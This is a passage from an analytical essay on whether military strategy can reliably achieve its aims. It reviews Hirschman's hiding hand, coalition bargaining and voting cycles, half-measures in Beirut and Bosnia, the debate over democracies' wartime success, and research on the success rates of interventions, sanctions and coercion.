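Hirschman also had a more hopeful idea about surprises. In 1967, after studying 11 development projects, he proposed that planners underestimate both the difficulties ahead and their own ability to solve them, and that the two errors offset each other. A "hiding hand" conceals the difficulties, so people start projects they would otherwise have refused, and then find solutions because they have no choice. Conversable Economist's *The Iron Law of Megaprojects vs. the Hiding Hand Principle* (2019) quotes his conclusion that such people "sometimes even succeed."

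One of Hirschman's examples was a paper mill at Karnaphuli, in what is now Bangladesh. Soon after it opened, 85 percent of the bamboo forests meant to supply it died. The managers found other sources of pulp and ended up with a more varied supply. Hirschman thought the planners would probably never have built the mill if they had foreseen the problem.

Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015), in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, tested the idea on a much larger sample, using Flyvbjerg's data on 2,062 large construction projects built between 1927 and 2013. Flyvbjerg reasoned that if Hirschman was right, benefits would exceed their forecasts by more than costs did. This happened in about a fifth of the projects. In the rest, they saw the Hiding Hand's "evil twin," which hides both the difficulties and how poorly people will cope with them. Psychologists call this kind of optimism the planning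 fallacy.

Other researchers objected to the test. Lepenies (2018), in *Statistical Tests as a Hindrance to Understanding*, blamed the statistical method rather than Hirschman's principle. Ika (2018), in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, complained that Flyvbjerg had ignored projects' lifetime costs and benefits and the problem-solving that Hirschman cared about. He looked instead for projects that went badly during construction and still succeeded. Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins (2023), in *A Test of Hirschman's Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects*, did something similar for dams, counting a dam as a success if its lifetime benefits exceeded its costs.

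| Test | Projects | What counts as the hiding hand | Hiding hand | Planning fallacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flyvbjerg | 2,062 of many kinds | Benefits beat their forecast by more than costs did | About 20% | About 80% |
| Ika | 161 funded by the World Bank | Badly managed, but successful | 13% | 3.1% |
| Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins | 43 dams funded by the World Bank | Over budget, but worth building | 33% | 21% |

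Much of the disagreement comes from definitions. Suppose planners expect a dam to cost 100 and bring benefits of 200, but it costs 150 and brings 220. Flyvbjerg would count the dam against Hirschman because costs exceeded the forecast by 50 percent and benefits by only 10 percent. Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins would count it in his favor because it ran over budget and still produced a net gain of 70. But the planners had expected a net gain of 100, which could absorb the extra cost without anyone solving any problems.

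Another weakness of the dam study is that it valued each dam's electricity at the cost of producing it from fossil fuels, so a dam could beat its forecast simply because fuel became more expensive. Still, 23 of the 43 dams ran well over budget, and 14 of those were worth building anyway. If planners had canceled every dam that was going to overrun, they would have lost more than they saved.

Flyvbjerg's *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* (2018) accepts that Hirschman's hiding hand exists but maintains that it is a special case. A later analysis of the same 2,062 projects supports this view. According to the construction magazine ENR, projects with large cost overruns also tended to have large benefit shortfalls, so difficulties did not usually lead to solutions good enough to make up for them. None of these tests can show whether the planners would have refused to start if they had known what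 was coming, which is half of Hirschman's claim.

War is also harder than a construction project because an opponent can create difficulties on purpose and adapt when they are overcome. The managers at Karnaphuli had to replace the bamboo that died, but once they had found other pulp, they faced no enemy looking for a new way to hurt them. In war, unexpected difficulties stimulate both sides. Germany's plan forced the British navy to try convoys in 1917, and the navy discovered that they worked after all.

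## Can a strategy survive political bargaining?

The strategist's own side has to agree on a strategy before trying it against an enemy. In Betts's ninth critique, the skeptic argues that democratic politics keeps a government from setting clear goals and sticking to them. In the tenth, the skeptic argues that compromise works well for settling political disputes but produces military plans that achieve nothing.

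### Aims that nobody ranks

Suppose a government wants to relieve a besieged city, keep its own losses low and stay on good terms with a neighboring power. Its generals need to know which aim to give up first if they can't achieve all three. But a politician assembling a majority needs to avoid ranking the aims. One party cares most about the city, another about casualties and another about the neighbor. All of them will vote for a resolution that promises everything, but at least one may walk out if the leader ranks the aims.

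NATO's 19 governments could agree to bomb Serbia in 1999 partly because they did not settle whether Kosovo would become independent. Leaving that question open held the alliance together through 11 weeks of bombing, but after the bombing stopped, it left the governments with the dilemma Betts described.

Graham Allison estimated in *Essence of Decision* that finding the preferred option is normally "about 10 percent" of the work of getting a government to achieve what it wants. The rest is persuading other officials and getting organizations to act. The figure is one scholar's guess, and later historians corrected his account of the Cuban missile crisis. But if the estimate is even roughly right, most of the work remains after an analyst has found the best strategy.

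Political competition doesn't always prevent a consistent strategy. Containment lasted through nine American presidents from both parties, who seldom questioned the goal of containing the Soviet Union, though they argued constantly about how to do it.

### A cabinet that contradicts itself

Even if every official has clear preferences, the group may not. Suppose a cabinet of three is deciding what to do about a war. The defense minister thinks the country should win or get out. The foreign minister wants to use limited force but would rather escalate than abandon an ally. The finance minister wants to leave, but if the country has to fight, he wants it to fight cheaply.

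| Minister | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Full force | Withdrawal | Limited force |
| Foreign | Limited force | Full force | Withdrawal |
| Finance | Withdrawal | Limited force | Full force |

If the ministers vote on the options in pairs, full force beats withdrawal by two to one, because only the finance minister prefers withdrawal. Withdrawal beats limited force by two to one, because only the foreign minister prefers limited force. Limited force beats full force by two to one, because only the defense minister prefers full force. Each minister's preferences are consistent, but the cabinet's form a cycle, and people would call a single minister with such preferences confused. The French mathematician Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785.

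Whoever decides the order of the votes can therefore decide the policy.

| First vote | Winner | Winner then faces | Final policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full force or withdrawal | Full force | Limited force | Limited force |
| Withdrawal or limited force | Withdrawal | Full force | Full force |
| Limited force or full force | Limited force | Withdrawal | Withdrawal |

If the cabinet votes in the order shown in the top row, it chooses limited force, although two of its three members would rather leave.

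The cycle depends on the defense minister's view that limited force is the worst option. If he preferred it to withdrawal, limited force would beat both alternatives whatever the order of the votes. Such bargaining produces either a policy that depends on the order of the votes or the half-measure that the tenth critique warns about.

Real cabinets seldom vote on every pair of options, but the order in which they consider plans still matters. In December 1981 the Israeli cabinet opposed Defense Minister Ariel Sharon's plan for a large invasion of Lebanon. The following May it voted 11 to 7 for a reduced version, but Prime Minister Menachem Begin thought the majority too small to act on. In June, after Palestinian gunmen wounded Israel's ambassador in London, the cabinet voted 14 to 2 to advance 40 kilometers. On the second day of the war Sharon asked to advance to the Beirut-Damascus road,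 and the cabinet agreed.

The political scientist Dan Reiter (2010), in *A Closer Look at Case Studies on Democracy, Selection Effects, and Victory*, takes these votes as evidence that elected politicians kept control of the war. They did approve each step, but by mid-June the cabinet had accepted in stages much of what it had refused as a whole, and Israeli troops were outside Beirut.

### Half-measures

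Betts illustrates the tenth critique with Ruritania, an imaginary country switching from driving on the left to driving on the right. Either rule is safe if everyone follows it. A government that tries to please supporters of both rules by changing gradually, with trucks switching one month and cars the next, will cause head-on collisions.

A military half-measure can fail in much the same way, by imposing most of the burdens of a serious effort without the benefit. Betts includes the American deployment in Beirut in 1982–83 among his examples. In August 1982, with the Israeli army besieging the city, about 800 US Marines landed alongside French and Italian troops to oversee the departure of Palestinian fighters. They finished the job and left in just over two weeks. Within days, a bomb killed Lebanon's president-elect, and Lebanese militiamen massacred Palestinian civilians in the Sabra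 and Shatila refugee camps. President Reagan then sent the Marines back.

This time their purpose was much less clear. Reagan's secretary of state, George Shultz, wanted the United States to help the Lebanese government regain control of the country, while his defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, did not want the Marines there at all. Reagan settled on a force of about 1,200, later somewhat larger, whose official mission was "presence." It was far too small to pacify Beirut and had orders to stay out of the fighting. Then in September 1983 American warships shelled militias that were fighting the Lebanese army, which made the Marines look like a party to the civil war. On October 23 a suicide bomber drove a truck into their barracks and killed 241 American servicemen. The force left four months later.

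The United Nations sent peacekeepers to Bosnia while the war there was still going on. In 1993 the Security Council declared six besieged towns "safe areas." The UN secretary-general reported that deterring attacks on them would take about 34,000 more troops, but the Council authorized a "light option" of about 7,600. Governments also disagreed about bombing the Bosnian Serbs, who were besieging the towns, so NATO made only occasional small strikes.

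The two half-measures undermined each other. In May 1995, after a NATO air strike, the Bosnian Serbs took more than 300 peacekeepers hostage, and governments with troops on the ground became even more reluctant to bomb. In July, Serb forces overran Srebrenica, which a few hundred lightly armed Dutch soldiers guarded, and murdered about 8,000 men and boys. The outside powers moved their most exposed troops out of reach and began a sustained bombing campaign only after the massacre. Croatian and Bosnian government armies were advancing at the same time, and the war ended that autumn.

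Neither case proves that a full effort would have worked. A large American army in Beirut might have faced a larger insurgency. But the United States could have stayed out of Lebanon altogether, which would have turned out better than the Marines' second mission did.

### When compromise works

The political scientist Samuel Huntington thought the skeptic's complaint rested on a misunderstanding of policy. In *The Common Defense* (1961), he wrote that American military policy was the product of competing purposes and could not be deduced from a single national goal. A country wants security, low taxes and friendly allies at the same time. A plan that served only one of these aims might be clear, but it would be bad policy. On this view, the statesman's main task is to reconcile the aims.

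Huntington explains why governments have to bargain, but the enemy takes no part in the bargain and won't respect it. Whether the resulting strategy works depends on what the government compromised on. Betts offers two tests.

His first test is whether the aim can be achieved in part. Suppose a plan calls for sending 10,000 troops abroad, at a cost of 10 per thousand, to achieve something worth 150. If the troops are escorting food convoys, half as many might get half the food through, but if they are keeping an army out of a town, half as many may lose the town.

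| Troops sent | Cost | Net result if the aim can be met by degrees | Net result if it takes all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 75 − 50 = +25 | 0 − 50 = −50 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 150 − 100 = +50 | 150 − 100 = +50 |

When an aim can be achieved by degrees, a compromise produces a result halfway between the two sides' proposals, and a government can also advance by the small steps that the political scientist Charles Lindblom defended. But when the aim is all or nothing, a compromise is worse than either proposal. The UN had both kinds of aim in Bosnia. Its convoys fed many people even though the Serbs blocked some of them, but a safe area failed in its purpose if the Serbs could enter it.

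Planners often don't know where the threshold is, so they can't always tell whether a cut from 10,000 troops to 8,000 is harmless or fatal. Walling, whom Classics of Strategy quotes, also objects that moderate threats may call for a response between all and nothing.

Betts's second test is whether the compromise scales back the goal or only the means. If one faction wants to send 100,000 troops to occupy a country and another wants to stay home, they could agree to attempt the occupation with 50,000, which would leave the army with the original task and half the troops it needs. Or they could agree to send 50,000 to protect a single province. Both plans are compromises, but only the second gives the army a task it may be able to do.

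The first American mission in Beirut had even fewer Marines than the second, but its aim, overseeing the Palestinians' departure, was small enough for them to achieve. In the Gulf in 1991, President Bush limited the aim to freeing Kuwait and weakening Iraq, which helped to keep Arab governments in the coalition. He then sent more than 500,000 troops to achieve it. But a lower aim leaves something undone, and in Iraq it left Saddam Hussein in power. The enemy may also attack the protected province anyway.

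### The wartime alliance

The alliance against Germany in the Second World War depended on compromise, and Betts counts it as a success. In 1942 the American military chiefs wanted to invade France that year or the next. The British feared a disaster and preferred to weaken Germany first by attacking around the edges of its territory. In July Roosevelt overruled his own chiefs and agreed to land in North Africa instead. The Allies went on to Sicily and Italy in 1943, and the British committed themselves to a 1944 invasion of France.

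The result may have been better than either side's preference. Many historians think an invasion in 1942 would have failed, and the Americans' insistence stopped the British from putting the invasion off again. The alliance also did well on Betts's tests. The Allies could wear Germany down by degrees, since every division Germany sent to Italy was one it couldn't use elsewhere. A landing in France was closer to all or nothing, and the Allies committed more resources to it. Early in 1944 they enlarged the plan from three beaches to five and delayed the landing by a month, partly to collect more landing craft.

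Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union also postponed arguments about aims that might have split them. They agreed on unconditional surrender but left much of eastern Europe's future unsettled, and Poland suffered for it afterward.

However, the alliance was strong enough to withstand some muddle. Desch (2002), in *Democracy and Victory*, calculates that the Allies outproduced Germany and its partners in iron and steel by 3.8 to 1. He also notes that about 85 percent of the German army was on the Soviet front for most of the war. British and American leaders could spend two years arguing about invading France because the Soviet army was doing most of the fighting.

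### Do democracies choose their wars better?

If rival parties and institutions ruin strategy, democracies should do badly in war. Reiter and Stam (1998), in *Democracy, War Initiation, and Victory*, used all interstate wars from 1816 to 1982 to test theories that predict democracies will do well. One theory is that elected leaders are likely to lose office if they start a losing war, so they start only wars they expect to win. Open debate should also give them better estimates of their chances.

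They found that democracies that started wars were significantly more likely to win them, after allowing for strategy, terrain and military strength. Democracies that were attacked also did better than other countries, though the relationship was weaker. Reiter and Stam (2002) argue in *Democracies at War* that public support falls as casualties rise, so elected leaders are also willing to settle for less than outright victory, which in Betts's terms means lowering the end.

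Desch went back over the wars since 1815 and found that the more democratic side had won 36 of 51, or 71 percent. But he thought most of these wars were unfair tests of democracy's effect, for reasons such as one side being far stronger or a dictatorship having done most of the democracies' fighting. In the 21 wars he considered fair fights, the more democratic side won 12, or 57 percent. You would get at least 12 heads in 21 tosses of a fair coin about a third of the time. When Desch analyzed only the fair fights, the effect of democracy was no longer statistically significant.

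Reiter and Stam objected that Desch had skewed the results by discarding so many cases, and Desch replied in a paper also titled *Democracy and Victory* (2003). His own figures partly support their objection. His estimate of democracy's effect hardly changed, from 0.0359 with all the cases to 0.0364 with only the fair fights, but the margin of error more than doubled as the number of observations fell from 197 to 34. The estimate from the smaller sample was too imprecise to confirm the effect, which does not mean the effect had disappeared.

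Desch has a better argument about where the advantage comes from. By his count, Britain has won 81 percent of its wars since 1648 and 89 percent of those in the data since 1815, so it seems to have won nearly as often before it became a democracy. Its wealth and its position as an island may explain both its victories and its democracy. Desch also reran one of Reiter and Stam's models and found that democracy had almost the same effect for countries under attack as for those that attacked. That counts against the theory that democracies win by choosing their wars carefully, because a country under attack hasn't chosen its war.

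In *The Bar Fight Theory of International Conflict*, Graham, Gartzke and Fariss (2015) studied wars from 1816 to 2000 and found that democracies owe most of their greater success to fighting alongside larger coalitions. If so, the skeptic is overlooking the armies that allies bring, even if keeping those allies together makes a country's aims vaguer.

Lytvyn and Demchenko (2026), in *Political Regimes and Institutional Design as Factors in War*, looked at who holds power within a government. In 59 wars between 1919 and 2020, states with dominant parliaments won 39 of the 85 times they took part (46 percent), while states with dominant presidents or monarchs won 17 of 50 (34 percent). These figures don't support the skeptic, but they are only weak evidence against him, because they don't adjust for military strength or allies, and some of the states with dominant parliaments were not democracies.

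Another critic, Downes (2009), in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?*, found that the advantage of democracies is no longer statistically significant when the analysis includes wars that ended in a draw. He also studied Lyndon Johnson's decision to escalate in Vietnam. Johnson's top officials expected a long and costly stalemate, but Johnson feared that pulling out would cause a backlash and destroy his domestic program. The debate continued in *Another Skirmish in the Battle over Democracies and War* (Reiter, Stam and Downes 2009), and Reiter later replied that a president who worries about political attacks is behaving just as the theory assumes. But the theory is meant to explain why democracies avoid wars they don't expect to win, and fear of political attacks helped push Johnson into such a war.

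In a September 1964 poll that Reiter cites, 45 percent of Americans wanted to keep supporting South Vietnam as before, 36 percent wanted to attack the North, and 19 percent wanted to withdraw. No option had a majority, so a cycle like the imaginary cabinet's was possible. But withdrawal would have beaten continued support only if more than 31 of the 36 percent who favored attacking had ranked withdrawal second. That seems unlikely, so continued support, the middle option, would probably have beaten both of the others.

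Johnson moved beyond that option in 1965 but still avoided the extremes. He bombed the North without invading it and eventually sent more than 500,000 troops to the South. About two thirds of the public approved of his policy in the months after he escalated, but by 1968 the war had become so unpopular that he did not run for reelection.

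## How often do strategies achieve their aims?

A single war can't show how often strategy works, whether skeptics point to Vietnam or their opponents point to the Gulf War. Betts wrote that only a massive systematic study could begin to show that. No single study has settled the question, but researchers have counted the results of wars, interventions, threats and sanctions, and some have tried to separate the effect of strategy from the effect of strength.

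### Does strategy matter once strength is counted?

In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle found that common measures of strength, such as population and the size of the armed forces, predicted the winners of wars since 1900 little better than chance. That leaves more room for strategy to affect the outcome than if the stronger side nearly always won.

Biddle thought the missing factor was how armies use their troops. Since about 1917, the armies that fight best have spread out, used cover, moved in small groups while their artillery suppressed enemy fire, and defended in depth with reserves behind the front. In July 1944 the British attacked near Caen with control of the air and far more tanks than the Germans, but their tanks advanced bunched together against a deep defense, and the attack stalled. In March 1918 the Germans had a smaller advantage but broke through,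 because the British had packed too many troops into their forward positions.

Biddle chose these battles because strength alone predicted the wrong result, so we can't use them to estimate how often that happens. They also concern winning ground, which is only a means to a war's larger aims. Germany's breakthrough in 1918 was a great tactical success, but Germany still lost the war that autumn.

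Allan Stam studied whole wars in *Win, Lose, or Draw* (1996). He sorted strategies into maneuver (to break up the enemy's army by speed and surprise), attrition (to wear it down), and punishment (to make the war too painful to continue). He found that the type of strategy affected who won, even after allowing for the two sides' strength.

*The Duration of Interstate Wars, 1816–1985* (Bennett and Stam, 1996) studied how long wars last using hazard analysis, which estimates the chance that a war still under way will end in the next period. Strategy, terrain and military strength affected duration more than whether the countries were democracies. Strategic surprise had little effect on average, which fits poorly with the view that strategy is mainly a clever opening move.

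Sorting strategies into so few types lets researchers compare wars a century apart, but it treats good and bad plans of attrition as the same strategy. These results therefore show that the type of strategy matters, but they provide much less evidence about whether a particular plan was good.

### When the weaker side wins

In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft studied wars in which one side was much stronger. He measured each side's strength by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's figure because large powers have commitments elsewhere. He included a war if the stronger side still had at least a five-to-one advantage. By this measure, the United States had an advantage of about 50 to 1 over North Vietnam in 1965.

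Ivan Arreguín-Toft divided strategies into direct ones, which attack the enemy's armed forces, and indirect ones, which attack its will to fight. The weaker side's indirect strategy is guerrilla warfare, and the stronger side's is what he calls barbarism, mainly the systematic killing or imprisonment of civilians. He expected the stronger side to win when both sides used the same approach, because nothing would then protect the weaker side from its enemy's greater strength. When the approaches differed, he expected the war to drag on until the stronger side gave up.

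In a reading note on the longer version of his study, the French Ministry of Defence (2013) gives the number of wars from 1800 to 2003 on which his percentages are based.

| Approaches of the two sides | Wars | Stronger side won | Weaker side won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 151 | 76.8% | 23.2% |
| Opposite | 22 | 36.4% | 63.6% |

The earlier article, which stops in 1998, gives almost the same percentages, and the gap between them would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. Wars between opposite approaches also lasted longer, an average of 4.9 years against 2.7. But there were only 22 such wars, and if they were a random sample from a larger set, the stronger side's true success rate could be anywhere from about 20 to 57 percent. Many records of colonial wars also omit both troop numbers and strategies, and Arreguín-Toft counts stalemates as defeats for the stronger side.

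Arreguín-Toft's main rival was Andrew Mack, who argued in 1975 that weak countries beat strong ones because they care more about winning, since usually only the weak country is fighting for survival. Arreguín-Toft objected that this can't explain why weaker sides have been winning more often. They won about 12 percent of wars against much stronger opponents in the first half of the 19th century and 55 percent after 1950, although the gap in strength was no smaller.

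His theory explains only a little of that rise. The share of wars with opposite approaches grew from 5.9 percent to 22.2 percent over the same period. If the success rates in the table had applied throughout, that growth would have raised the weaker side's share of victories from about 26 percent to 32 percent. Most of the change must have come from something else, perhaps the spread of nationalism or of cheap modern rifles, though the choice of approach still seems to matter within any one period.

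Strategies can also change during a war. In Vietnam, the North's regular units lost most of their pitched battles against the Americans, so the North put more of its effort into guerrilla warfare. The United States controlled only its own approach, so it couldn't ensure that the two sides' approaches matched.

### How often interventions reach their aims

A country can win a war without achieving its political aim. In *Characteristics of Successful U.S. Military Interventions*, Kavanagh, Frederick and colleagues (2019) at RAND, an American policy institute, tried to measure how often the United States achieved its political objectives in 145 interventions by land, air and sea from 1898 to 2016. They judged that it did so about 63 percent of the time. The rate has fallen as American aims have become more ambitious.

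The 63 percent figure depends on what counts as an intervention. *Introducing the Military Intervention Project* (Kushi and Toft 2023) uses a wider definition and counts almost 400 since 1776, about half of them from 1950 onward. It counts more interventions in those 70 years than RAND does in 119. Nobody knows whether including the smaller operations that RAND left out would raise or lower the success rate.

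The political scientist Patricia Sullivan compared aims that an army can achieve by force alone with aims that need the other side's compliance, which is close to Schelling's distinction between brute force and coercion. According to her Scholars Strategy Network profile, *Patricia L. Sullivan*, interventions by major powers lasted 15 months on average and 75 percent succeeded when force alone could achieve the aim. When the aim depended on compliance, they lasted 36 months and fewer than half succeeded.

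The United States pursued both kinds of aim in its two wars with Iraq. In *Power play*, a University of Georgia article about her research, Sullivan classes driving the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in 1991 and overthrowing Saddam Hussein in 2003 as aims that force could achieve. Ending the sectarian violence after 2003 was much harder because it required Iraqis to cooperate.

These figures support the advice to rely on control where the aim allows it, but they don't prove that control caused the difference in success. Aims that depend on compliance also tend to be larger and vaguer. Expelling an army from a small country would be easier than building a government even if both needed the same amount of cooperation.

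RAND's *Limited Intervention* finds that in civil wars, foreign interventions of at least 1,000 soldiers roughly double the chance of a negotiated settlement but don't make victory more likely, however many troops go. Settlement is the easier aim here even though, unlike victory, it requires the rebels' consent. Foreign troops can probably convince rebels that they will never take the capital, which gives them a reason to bargain, even if the troops can't find and destroy the rebel forces. Wars with foreign interventions also last 50 to 60 percent longer, though governments may be more likely to intervene in wars that were going to be long anyway.

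### Threats and bombing

Governments often try to get what they want without invading. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 200 military threats made between 1918 and 2001 to change another government's behavior. Most of the threats failed, and those from countries with nuclear weapons were no more likely to succeed than the rest, perhaps because nobody believes a country would use such weapons over a minor dispute.

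Bombing has a mixed record, and its success depends on the target. In *Bombing to Win*, Pape found that bombing civilians to break a country's will rarely worked, while bombing its army to stop it carrying out its military plan worked much more often. Michael Horowitz and Dan Reiter tested this in *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?* (2001), using attempts at coercion from the air between 1917 and 1999. Governments were more likely to give way if their armed forces were vulnerable, but the vulnerability of their civilians made no difference.

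Even successful coercion therefore depends partly on control. A government whose army can no longer hold its ground has less to gain from refusing the coercer's demands, whatever it thinks of the messages that accompany the bombing.

### Sanctions

Researchers have counted economic sanctions more thoroughly than almost any other tool of statecraft. In the standard database, Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott of the Peterson Institute for International Economics give each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the government imposing the sanctions got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiply the scores and call the case a success if the product is at least 9. A complete political victory (4) to which sanctions contributed a little (2) therefore scores 8 and counts as a failure.

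In *How and When Do Sanctions Work?*, Biersteker and van Bergeijk summarize a database of almost 200 cases, in which sanctions failed about two times in three. They succeeded nearly half the time when trade with the sanctioning country was worth more than 10 percent of the target's economy. In the 2007 edition of the data, sanctions that sought a modest policy change succeeded about half the time, compared with 31 percent for those that sought to change or democratize a regime.

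The United Nations has increasingly aimed its sanctions at particular people, companies or goods instead of whole countries. Biersteker, Eckert and colleagues (2018) introduced data on these targeted sanctions in *UN targeted sanctions datasets (1991–2013)*, dividing them into 56 episodes. *Designing UN Targeted Sanctions* explains that they rated how well each episode served each of three purposes: coercing the target into changing its behavior, constraining it by cutting off money or supplies, and signaling disapproval.

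The sanctions coerced their targets 10 percent of the time, and constrained or sent a signal to them 27 percent of the time. Cutting off a militia's money resembles control, because it works whether or not the militia's leader changes his mind. The gap is therefore in the same direction as Sullivan's. But there were only 56 episodes, so the 10 percent represents no more than about six successes. The 27 percent also averages constraint with signaling, which is a much easier aim than stopping a war, so it doesn't show how well constraint did on its own.

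### Researchers who know the result

Researchers usually classify a war years after it ended, when they know who won. Knowing the outcome can affect their judgment even if they try to be fair, and sometimes it also affects the rules they use to classify wars. Under one of Arreguín-Toft's criteria, a bombing campaign counts as barbarism if the attacker kept accepting civilian deaths after its own assessments cast serious doubt on whether the bombing worked. A campaign that avoided targeting civilians and succeeded quickly would never meet that condition. The rule therefore places some failed campaigns in a category he expected to fail and leaves out similar campaigns that succeeded.

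If the strategies changed during a war, he also classifies the war by its final phase. Britain's war in South Africa, from 1899 to 1902, counts as a match between two indirect strategies because it ended with Boer guerrillas fighting an army that put civilians in concentration camps. But the final phase decided the war, so classifying wars this way makes any theory about matching strategies easier to confirm.

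What counts as success is even more open to disagreement. In 1997 Pape re-examined an earlier edition of the sanctions database, which listed 40 successes in 115 cases, and accepted five of the 40.

| What Pape concluded about the 40 successes | Cases |
|---|---|
| Force, used or threatened, settled the dispute | 18 |
| No evidence that the target gave in | 8 |
| Not really economic sanctions | 6 |
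| Unclear | 3 |
| Sanctions succeeded | 5 |

The success rate for the same cases is thus either 35 percent or 4 percent. Pape wanted to know whether sanctions can replace force, so he had reason to exclude cases in which a government used both. But governments rarely use sanctions alone, as Biersteker and van Bergeijk point out, and sanctions and force may work together. If a country gives in because it faces both bankruptcy and invasion, Pape does not count the case as a success for sanctions, even though the threat of invasion might have failed without them.

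When a government changes its aim during a war, a researcher also has to decide which aim to measure success against. In Korea, the United States achieved Truman's original aim but not the larger one he adopted after Inchon. Researchers could reduce this problem by recording each government's aims from documents written before the fighting started. But governments are often vague about their aims at that point, as in the Kosovo war.

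### Easy victories that nobody counts

Studies of wars and sanctions leave out the easiest cases, because a government that expects to lose can give in to a threat and so avoid war.

Suppose a country threatens 100 others with sanctions. Forty give in at once. The country imposes sanctions on the other 60, and 20 of them eventually give in. A researcher who counts only the sanctions that were imposed will report a success rate of 33 percent, although the policy worked in 60 percent of cases. Something like this seems to happen, because Biersteker and van Bergeijk report that threatening sanctions works better than imposing them. When a country has to impose sanctions, the target has usually underestimated its resolve or decided that it can bear the losses.

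The same problem affects the wars Arreguín-Toft studied. The stronger side won about 72 percent of them, but the weaker countries that chose to fight at odds of five to one or worse probably had unusual reasons to think they could hold out. Countries without such reasons tended to submit, so the stronger side achieved its aims without a battle.

Selection can also make strategies look better than they are. Governments avoid many wars they expect to lose, which is how Reiter and Stam explain the victories of democracies. The record includes only interventions that leaders thought promising enough to try, so it can't show how the rejected ones would have turned out. The two biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. The balance may well differ between invasions, which governments seldom start lightly, and sanctions, which they often impose because the public wants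 them to do something.

### What would have happened anyway

To judge a 63 percent success rate for US interventions, we need to estimate how often the United States would have got what it wanted without intervening. If that would have happened in 55 cases out of 100, the interventions added 8 successes; if it would have happened in only 20, they added 43.

*Assessing Trade-Offs in U.S. Military Intervention Decisions* (Frederick, Kavanagh and colleagues, 2021) came closest to measuring this baseline. It covers 286 wars and crises since 1945 in which important American interests were at stake, including many in which the United States did not intervene. When the United States stayed out, events moved in its favor more often than against it. *Why U.S. Military Interventions Fail and What to Do About It* (Kavanagh and Frederick, 2023) concludes that in many cases the United States could probably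 have achieved its goals without force.

That conclusion calls for caution, because presidents don't choose at random when to intervene. They may stay out of crises that are already going well and send troops to the ones that look desperate. Interventions would then have a worse record than restraint even if every one of them helped, just as people in hospital are sicker than people at home. Frederick and colleagues tried to get around this by studying four historical crises in detail and asking what would have happened if the decision had been different, but no one can check their answers, because the alternatives never happened.

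The right baseline also depends on the aim. If two evenly matched countries fight a war that one of them must win, each would win half the time by luck alone. A demand that a dictator resign has no such obvious baseline. Sanctions that succeed 10 percent of the time may be nearly useless if 9 percent of the targets would have given in anyway, and impressive if almost none would have.

### Between chance and control

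Even with these problems, the figures are strong evidence against reliable control. The United States was the world's strongest military power for much of the period that RAND studied, yet it missed its aims in more than a third of its interventions. Governments that try to change an opponent's mind fail more often than they succeed. Anyone who claims that a competent government can usually get what it plans for would have to show that researchers have misjudged a very large number of cases, all in the same direction.

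Pure chance doesn't fit the evidence either. If results had nothing to do with what governments attempted, aims that force can achieve would succeed about as often as aims that need compliance, and bombing armies would work about as often as bombing cities. Instead, the differences are large, and several appear in data that different researchers collected for different purposes.

Strategy includes choosing the aim, so it can affect the odds of success even if, as a skeptic might argue, circumstances make easy aims succeed and hard ones fail whoever is in charge. A government that knows how poorly coercion works can improve its odds by choosing an aim it is more likely to achieve. For example, it can decide to expel an army and leave the regime in power, or to demand a suspect's extradition instead of general respect for human rights.

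It is harder to say whether a skilled strategist does much better than a careless one with the same army, enemy and aim. Suppose half of the leaders in RAND's data were skilled and half were careless. A 63 percent success rate overall would be equally consistent with the skilled leaders succeeding 80 percent of the time and the careless ones 46 percent, or with rates of 68 and 58 percent. Researchers would need to observe different leaders facing the same war to distinguish between such possibilities.

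## If plans fail so often, is it still worth making them?

A government that distrusts its own plans still has to decide what to do. Betts concluded that strategy is often, but not always, an illusion, and he ended his article with advice for such governments.

### Betts's cautions

Betts advised governments to use force only rarely when the two sides are closely matched. A much stronger country can withstand a good deal of friction, as the coalition did when bad weather disrupted its bombing of Iraq in 1991, but between equals the same disruption might decide the war.

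He also recommended simple plans. Suppose a plan has eight independent steps, each with a 90 percent chance of success. The whole plan will succeed 43 percent of the time (0.9⁸), while a plan with three such steps will succeed 73 percent of the time (0.9³). Cutting five steps therefore helps more than raising each step's chance of success to 95 percent, which would bring the eight-step plan to 66 percent.

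To simplify a plan, though, a planner usually has to choose an aim that requires fewer things to go right, such as expelling an army without replacing the government that sent it. Just crossing out steps isn't enough, because the risks they addressed remain. If he drops the diplomacy meant to keep a neighbor out of the war, the neighbor may still join in, and the plan no longer accounts for that danger.

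Betts also cautions that civilian leaders should learn how military operations work. Those who don't know what an army can do, or how long an operation will take, can't judge whether it will serve their aims. His later article on the gap between policy and operations asks why senior officers insist on a clear strategy more than civilian officials do.

Normal careers do little to close this gap. Wirtz (2014), in *The Reluctant Theorist*, points out that most politicians spend their working lives on domestic matters, while most officers specialize in tactics, equipment or administration. Both then reach positions where they must connect fighting to politics. Officers who take time to study strategy may hurt their chances of promotion, because American promotion boards prefer operational experience.

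Finally, Betts wanted governments to fight for material interests. A government can roughly compare its losses with the value of a province or an oil supply, but it has no similar way to decide how many lives its reputation is worth. But a government that followed this advice strictly would have stayed out of Bosnia in 1995, where outside force helped to end the killing.

### Threats of middling size

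Betts developed this position in his 2012 book *American Force*. According to Walling, Betts was a hawk during the Cold War and became a dove afterward because he thought the threats had shrunk. He criticized the Clinton administration for halfhearted interventions and the second Bush administration for reckless ones. He argued against halfhearted interventions by quoting Clausewitz's remark that nobody who wants to cross a wide ditch begins by jumping halfway.

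Betts was especially wary of preventive wars, which a government launches to stop a threat that may appear later. Such a war is sure to do harm now, while its benefit depends on a long-range forecast. If a government did decide to fight, he wanted it to concentrate its forces and win quickly.

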